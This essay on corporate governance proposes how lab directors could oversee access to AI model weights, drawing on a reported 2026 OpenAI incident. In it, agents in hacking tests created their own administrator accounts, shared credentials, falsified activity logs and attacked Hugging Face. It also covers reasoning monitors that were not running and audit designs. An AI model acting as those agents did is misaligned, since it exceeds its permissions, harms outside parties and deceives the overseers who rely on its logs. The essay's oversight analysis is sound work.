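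OpenAI also hasn't explained what the committee's "oversight" of the review involved. The committee might have decided what the investigators should ask and questioned the on-call staff itself, or it might have read a draft of the report a week before publication. The choice of questions mattered because the review covered some decisions made by OpenAI's own managers.

METR's investigation can't fill this gap. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of the models. It praised the company for sharing so much, but OpenAI set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the period began on 26 June, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Either way, the scope excluded the team's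 observation in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could explain why agents joined the attack, but OpenAI didn't ask it to find out why people restarted the tests or whom they told.

In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have" instead of "could have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Neither account addresses whether anyone should have told the directors.

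### Who locked down the weights?

After the discovery, OpenAI made one of the largest changes to weight access that any lab has publicly described. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible, and had locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

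On 29 July, six days after the first lockdown, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same model family. It was easy to miss because it was getting little use. But the discovery suggests that even during an emergency, OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where the weights of a dangerous model were running. It might have helped if a director had asked for such a list in the spring.

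OpenAI doesn't say who ordered the lockdown. Its teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response, and OpenAI doesn't mention any approval by the SSC in its technical report. Locking down a model that has just attacked another company shouldn't have to wait for a committee, so a lack of approval wouldn't be a reason to criticise anyone.

Restoring access, by contrast, is seldom urgent. OpenAI says it is bringing models back one workload at a time, with restrictions and reviews, but doesn't identify who makes the final decision. Its new plan for such incidents is supposed to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. In describing the plan, OpenAI mentions security, safety and other specialist teams, but not notifying the SSC.

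### Would earlier notice have changed anything?

Earlier notice would have helped the directors only if it had come when they could do something useful with it. Suppose they met every three months and always received a frank security report. The attack started 46 days after the late May observation, so the chance of a scheduled meeting in between would have been about one in two. Even if there had been one, the people writing the report probably wouldn't have known about the message board.

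Calling directors on the night of 27 June would have done little more. They would have heard that some agents were behaving oddly in a hacking test and that the responders didn't think it necessary to stop the test. Most directors would have accepted that judgment. Requiring a director's permission to stop the test might even have made things worse by discouraging staff from acting on their own.

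The restart on 7 July was the best opportunity to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched after that date, so keeping testing off until staff understood what had happened would have at least delayed it. There was also time to call a meeting, because responders had found the unauthorised administrator account two days earlier and restarting a test is rarely urgent.

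A director wouldn't have needed much technical knowledge to ask what the agents had been doing with the administrator rights they had held for nine days. To answer, staff would have had to go through the preserved files, where they would have found supposedly isolated agents sharing commands and credentials. That might well have persuaded everyone to wait.

It might not have. The directors would have heard that engineers had found the flaw, closed it and reported it to the developer, which sounds like a solved problem. The McDonald's directors, in the case described earlier, accepted their chief executive's recommendation about a much simpler matter. It is also unclear how the SSC could have enforced a refusal, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so there was no release to halt. Still, management would have found it awkward to ignore a formal request from the committee.

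Better monitoring would have been more reliable than a well-timed phone call. OpenAI uses AI systems to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these tests.

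Directors could have found that gap months earlier by asking at a quarterly meeting which of OpenAI's most capable models ran without monitoring, and who had agreed to that. The question suits a quarterly meeting because the answer changes slowly and nobody has to respond within the hour. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It is not clear whether the directors had any part in that change.

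### Did OpenAI disband the team that assessed catastrophic risks?

Part-time directors depend on employees to explain which risks are serious. One team with this job was OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, days after disclosing the attack. The report, summarised in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

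OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what to call the change. Both accept that different senior people are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The arrangement has some advantages, since an expert on hacking is more likely to catch a weak argument about hacking. But the July incident was hard to classify because it involved security, the agents' behaviour and the design of a test. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' actions don't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. If no single team assesses such an incident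 as a whole, the head of safety has to do it, and the SSC then depends heavily on one manager's summary.

### How staff can reach the directors

In both cases, employees knew about problems before the directors did. In 2023, one of those employees, Sutskever, was also a director. Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to CBS News. Sutskever later sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, and much of its evidence came from Murati. The information reached the directors, but this depended on two of the company's most senior people being willing to act without the chief executive's knowledge, and most engineers wouldn't know which director to call.

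California's SB 53 has since created a more regular way for staff concerns to reach directors. Since January 2026, large AI developers have had to let staff who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in them. At OpenAI, Kolter should see the reports too, since he is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive.

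This could be valuable if an employee suspected an executive of misusing his access. It would have been less useful in May 2026, because the team that saw the message board didn't understand its significance and so had no obvious reason to file a report. Even if someone had filed one in late May, the directors might not have read it until August.

The channel also works only if employees feel safe using it, and that autumn OpenAI gave its safety staff reason to doubt that it was safe. Around the start of October, it dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

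Their accounts differ from the company's. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, and that it put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking anything.

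OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and people who are fired don't always know, or admit, all the reasons.

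Wang says OpenAI told her that she had read an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. In their joint letter, the three say that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive. If that is right, OpenAI dismissed an employee over access she had asked it to remove. OpenAI hasn't confirmed her version. But forgotten permissions are common in large companies, and one would expect a company to monitor a chief executive's inbox carefully.

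The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the SSC, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), though KJZZ describes the recipients as OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They also said they had kept in touch with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, at least some directors were talking to safety staff before October, which is more contact than OpenAI's published documents suggest. That would also mean those directors could check part of the company's explanation against what they remembered.

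OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping external auditors inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it made METR one of the four organisations that can assess its models from inside. An engineer who notices something odd about the approver list still has to decide whether to tell a director, and she will probably remember that a security guard walked Korbak out of the building.

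## What would let directors see and stop changes to access?

Directors could stop the most dangerous changes to access by reserving a handful of decisions each quarter for themselves, which would take a few hours. Finding out about changes that nobody brings to them is harder. They need people who can inspect the company's systems without asking management first, and labs have only started to give anyone that access.

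### One quarter at an invented lab

Suppose the invented lab from earlier sections makes 410 decisions about access between April and June. Of these, 400 are temporary grants, two of them to executives. Staff use emergency access six times. During one of those uses, they also switch off the logs for an hour because the logging software is causing the fault. Administrators change the approver list three times, once to add 36 people on 3 April. The head of security changes the access policy once.

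A committee of directors could review only the policy, all 410 decisions, or a short list of reserved matters. In this example, the reserved matters are changes to the policy, the list of approvers or the logging, and any grant of access to an executive.

| What the committee reviews | Decisions that reach it | Time per director, at ten minutes each | Misuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1 | 10 minutes | An administrator adds 36 approvers; an executive gets a model for private use; someone switches off the logs |
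| Reserved list | 7 (1 on policy, 3 on approvers, 2 on executives, 1 on logging) | 70 minutes | An engineer gives a false reason for an ordinary grant; someone passes off a reserved change as maintenance |
| Everything | 410 | About 68 hours | A bad request that looks like all the others |

Reviewing every request would probably be less safe than reviewing only those on the reserved list. A director with another job can't spend 68 hours a quarter reading requests, so she would soon approve them in batches, and the two grants to executives would go through with the other 398. Engineers would also wait days for permission to trace a fault. If the lab grew and made 4,000 grants a quarter, reading them all would take about 17 weeks of full-time work, while the reserved list might hardly grow.

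The reserved list would not catch an engineer who invents a good reason for access and finds two careless approvers. That is mainly the security team's job. The list is more useful against misuse by the people the security team reports to. No design based on reviewing decisions would catch an intruder that never requests access, like the OpenAI agents that created their own administrator accounts in the summer of 2026.

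### What belongs on the list

The lab's software would have to enforce the list of approvers. If an administrator can add 36 approvers by himself and tell the directors later, they find out too late to veto the change. If the software holds the change until a committee member confirms it, he has to explain it first. A director who heard that approvals were too slow might suggest eight approvers instead of 40. Eight people can form 28 pairs, compared with 780 for 40, so the lab would get faster approvals with much less risk that someone finds a careless pair.

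An executive could get around the rule on his own access grants by having an assistant request access, or by asking for a separate environment with its own approvers. So the list should cover people who work directly for executives, and any new environment that holds the weights.

Changes that tighten access should also go to the committee, because a chief executive who wanted a model to himself could make such a change, for example by cutting the approver list to himself and a friend. These changes could take effect at once and go to the committee afterwards, so that nobody has to wait before locking down a dangerous model.

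*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and his co-authors, proposes the nearest published model, an independent supervisor inside each lab. The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting AI agents work outside a sandbox. These are mostly larger decisions than a change to an approver list, but the design is similar. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company could write the triggers so that they never apply. A rule about "material" changes to access would be open to this, because management would decide what was material.

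### Emergencies

An engineer repairing a failed service at night can't wait for a director's approval. She should be able to make a reserved change first and get approval within a set time. If the committee hasn't confirmed the change by then, the software should reverse it, because otherwise a busy committee may never review it. Rosenbacke and his co-authors suggest a similar limit on their supervisor, who could order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

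The time limit should depend on how much damage someone could do before it runs out. At the invented lab, copying out the two terabytes of weights takes about 56 hours, so a 72-hour limit would be too long and 24 hours would be safer. Logging might come back on after one hour. Automatic reversal could, for example, lock out an engineer halfway through a repair, so she would need to be able to phone one director for an extension.

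Staff might also call ordinary work an emergency to avoid the wait. The directors would notice only if someone told them how often staff used the emergency route.

### Would directors just say yes?

The McDonald's audit committee, described earlier, had a narrow decision to make and did what the chief executive suggested. A lab's directors could easily follow their own chief executive's suggestions in the same way seven times a quarter.

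One remedy is to give somebody the job of arguing against each request. *Who Can Say No?* cites the Catholic Church, which for about four centuries had an official argue against every candidate for sainthood. After the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries together. This suggests that the official had slowed canonisations, though it doesn't prove that the extra saints were undeserving. A director or outside adviser could do the same job for seven requests a quarter, but nobody could do it properly for 410.

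The committee could also count the requests that changed after someone objected. Rosenbacke and his co-authors think this is a better measure of control than the number of refusals, which may be high because directors are vigilant or because managers keep making bad requests. If no request has changed in two years, the directors' review is probably having little effect.

The paper also says that a power to stop something is unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. Testing would take little effort here. An auditor could ask an administrator to try adding a name to the approver list without a director's confirmation, and check whether the software blocks the change.

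### Writing down who decided

A reserved list works better if each request leaves a record. Rosenbacke and his co-authors propose a decision register, in which staff record each important decision before acting on it. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still undo the decision. Someone would later add the outcome.

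The entry for the change of 3 April would give the administrator's name, his reason and the name of the person who agreed. Even a director who only skimmed it might notice if nobody had objected because nobody had asked the security team.

The proposed register would name a person, rather than a committee, as the owner of each decision. Carlucci and her colleagues found that public documents often don't identify who is responsible for an access policy, and naming a person would help with this.

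They suggest a similar register for AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. The system that monitors an agent would record what the agent did, since OpenAI's agents had falsified their own activity logs. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so they treat its figures as rough. Expiry dates would suit human approvers as well. If the 36 new approvers had lost that role automatically after a month, somebody would have had to argue for keeping them.

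Writing seven entries a quarter would take little work, but writing 410 would annoy everyone and produce a lot of copied text. Staff may also record an objection only after the decision, so the register wouldn't show whether it could have changed anything. And if people expect blame whenever something goes wrong, they may make the decision that is easiest to defend. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A head of security might likewise refuse reasonable requests and slow down useful safety research.

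Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They also concede that the theories they draw on don't show that their proposals will work.

### Figures for everything else

Under a reserved list, directors would not see 398 of the quarter's 400 grants. They could still learn whether ordinary access was getting looser from a single page of figures. For the invented lab, the page might look like this:

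| Figure | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| People who can approve access to the weights | 4 | 40 |
| People who can change the access rules | 3 | 3 |
| People and AI agents with standing access to the weights | 11 | 19 |
| Exceptions to the policy still open after 90 days | 2 | 9 |
| Emergency uses | 5 | 6 |
| Emergency uses reviewed within three days | 5 | 2 |

A director doesn't need to understand the access system to ask why nobody reviewed four of the six emergency uses on time. This partly meets the objection that directors lack expertise. They would need more help to judge the answer, and could hire an adviser who doesn't work for the company.

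A large lab may already have to collect some of these figures. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act call for reports on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but give developers a lot of discretion over what to include. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, suggests what to report about insider threats, such as the number of people with each level of access, records of security violations, and how the company vets and monitors staff. The guide recommends sending these details to regulators in a confidential annex, because they could help a malicious insider. The lab could give the same annex to its committee with almost no extra work.

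Three months is a long time to wait for news of a change made in the first week. Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days if a change undermines the company's argument that using a model internally is safe. By that standard, the directors might have heard about the 36 approvers by 17 April, provided the safety argument depended on having few approvers and somebody noticed that the change undermined it.

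The people who write such reports are usually describing their own work, and they can make the figures look better without lying. If eight engineers share one account, the number of accounts with access stays low while the real risk goes up. A manager can close an exception and open an identical one the next day, so none is ever more than 90 days old.

The committee can make this harder by fixing the definitions itself and having software produce the figures directly from the access system, with logs that show whether anyone has altered them. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that an independent supervisor keep the raw records behind a lab's published numbers, check a sample and publish any change in how the lab counts. Delaney and colleagues say a company should explain why it leaves out any kind of evidence they list and present the best arguments against its own conclusions, and a committee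 could ask for both.

### A security chief with some protection

The head of security will report the figures more frankly if the chief executive can't punish her for them. The committee could meet her without other managers and require that nobody dismiss her, cut her pay or shrink her budget without its consent. At Facebook, only the privacy committee can dismiss the officers who run the company's privacy programme, which is a stronger power than a right to refuse consent.

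Protecting an official from dismissal isn't enough, because a company can sideline her while she keeps her title. The chief executive could move her best engineers to another team, or stop inviting her to the meetings where executives discuss new models. The committee would probably also need to hear about any reorganisation of the security team.

Protecting her has drawbacks. If she is bad at her job, the chief executive has to persuade several part-time directors of this before he can replace her, and the lab's security may suffer in the meantime. The committee can limit this delay by deciding quickly. The chief executive may also confide in her less.

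Her protection would be more useful with a fixed route for complaints, though somebody would still have to raise a concern. Rosenbacke and his co-authors propose that a concern go first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. If somebody at OpenAI had raised a formal concern about the unauthorised administrator account on 5 July 2026, and each step had a 24-hour limit, the directors would have heard about it by 6 July, a day before the tests restarted.

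The head of security also can't be fully independent, because she runs the controls she reports on. *Who Can Say No?* mentions that at NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. By that standard, the person who designed the approver system shouldn't be the only one to tell the directors that it works.

### Internal audit

Large companies usually handle this problem with an internal audit unit that reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how to set one up at an AI lab. It draws mostly on banks and other industries, because Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' overall controls.

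Internal audit gives directors a simple way to get something checked. The chief audit executive, who heads the unit, proposes a plan that usually covers the next 12 months, and the board approves it. If the committee wants the approver list compared with the policy every quarter, it can put this in the plan.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Access controls, logs and the protection of weights are part of the surrounding systems. Auditing these costs less than testing a model for dangerous abilities, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. The findings also stay accurate for longer.

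Governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews and documents, are cheaper still, so a company may be tempted to do nothing more. At the invented lab, a governance audit might not reveal the 36 new approvers. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that had documented risk registers and incident procedures. In 2017, hackers got in through known flaws it had failed to fix.

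The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the company and can keep sensitive information inside it, but they may have helped design the controls they are checking. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, though it may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. A company can also change this arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

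High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. That seems too infrequent for a lab growing as fast as Anthropic, which went from about 1,300 employees in 2025 to 5,300 by September 2026, because every new team brings new accounts and new exceptions. But a full audit takes several weeks, and doing one every quarter would take engineers away from other work, including security. After an incident, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

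Software could do much of the checking of access rules. Every hour, a program could compare the approver list with the last version the committee approved and alert the auditors to any difference. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of method continuous auditing. They consider it generally the most technically demanding option, but comparing two lists is easy. They also mention the problem of infinite regress, since somebody has to check that nobody has tampered with the program.

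Auditors could also sample the 398 ordinary grants that directors never see. If one grant is improper and the auditors check 40 at random, they have about a one in ten chance of finding it. If an engineer made one improper grant each quarter for a year, and the auditors ran the same check each quarter, they would have about a one in three chance of catching her. They would do better to pick suspicious grants, such as those made late at night or those that the same two friends always approve.

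Labs will worry about letting auditors see so much, and Gomez and colleagues agree that weights, logs and system settings are the most sensitive information an auditor could ask for. But an auditor checking access rules needs the settings and logs, not the weights. At worst, a careless auditor could reveal to an attacker whom to target, which would be bad but much less serious than leaking the model. A lab can reduce this risk by letting auditors read the settings only on its own machines and for a limited time. If it still refuses, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance and explain why.

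### Outside auditors

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their careers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want labs to give outsiders deep access so they can check what the labs claim about safety and security. Such an audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it protects information, uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. The public might get a summary, while directors and executives would get the full report. This would help a committee that otherwise hears about security only from management.

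Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At that level, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues.

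This limit is significant because an executive who secretly used a model for himself would be deceiving the auditors as well as the board. For now, an outside audit is better at finding careless access than access that someone powerful has hidden.

An audit also goes out of date. An auditor who approved the invented lab's controls on 2 April would have been wrong a day later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For example, a finding that the weights are well protected could assume that there are no more than ten approvers. The directors would then have to treat it as void on 3 April, even if the next audit was months away.

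The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has some reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want to make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between labs and auditing firms. The committee could also help by choosing the auditor itself.

### Evaluators inside the labs

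In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the removed material.

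Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before it publishes anything. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

These terms are good by industry standards. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR could presumably report that too many people could change Anthropic's access rules, since its findings can cover the company's practices. But six people have to choose what to look at. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab"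 and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His company may benefit from demand for more checking, but his point seems fair, given that Anthropic has thousands of employees.

The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

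In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If he is right, none of them is assigned to find out who can approve access to the weights.

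One of Apollo's conditions, particularly important for access, is that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had a private copy of a model, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need to find evidence in systems it might not be able to see. It could still say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

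The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They are in a dispute with the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there.

Evaluators at both companies can warn people about a problem, but *Who Can Say No?* found in October that no lab had yet described who outside it could stop anything. Directors already have the authority to stop management. Evaluators could therefore do more to control access if they reported their findings directly to a board committee, before anyone at the company edited them. The committee would get information that management hadn't written, and the evaluators' warnings would reach people who could act on them.

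### The committees promised in the White House accord

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 would create a connection of this kind. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company has to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of its board.

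The committee receives reports from the staff who operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated". If an auditor reported that 40 people could approve access to the invented lab's weights, the committee would be responsible for making sure management dealt with it.

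But the accord is mainly about what AI models do. The companies promise controls on capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and controls to prevent models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The published clauses don't mention employees' access to the weights or executives' use of models. A company could interpret the clauses as covering people's access too, because an agent that can change access rules is dangerous in much the same way as an employee who can. But it could also interpret them narrowly and leave people's access out of the auditor's instructions.

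The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can arrange a demanding audit or an easy one. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If the standards included a few common figures, such as how many people can approve access to weights and how many can change the rules, directors could compare their lab with the others.

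At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

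On this schedule, management may hire the auditor that is supposed to check it, and decide what the auditor will examine, a month before the committee first meets to review compliance. The committee could still ask to see the contract in January, add access rules to what the auditor examines, and reserve the right to choose the next auditor.
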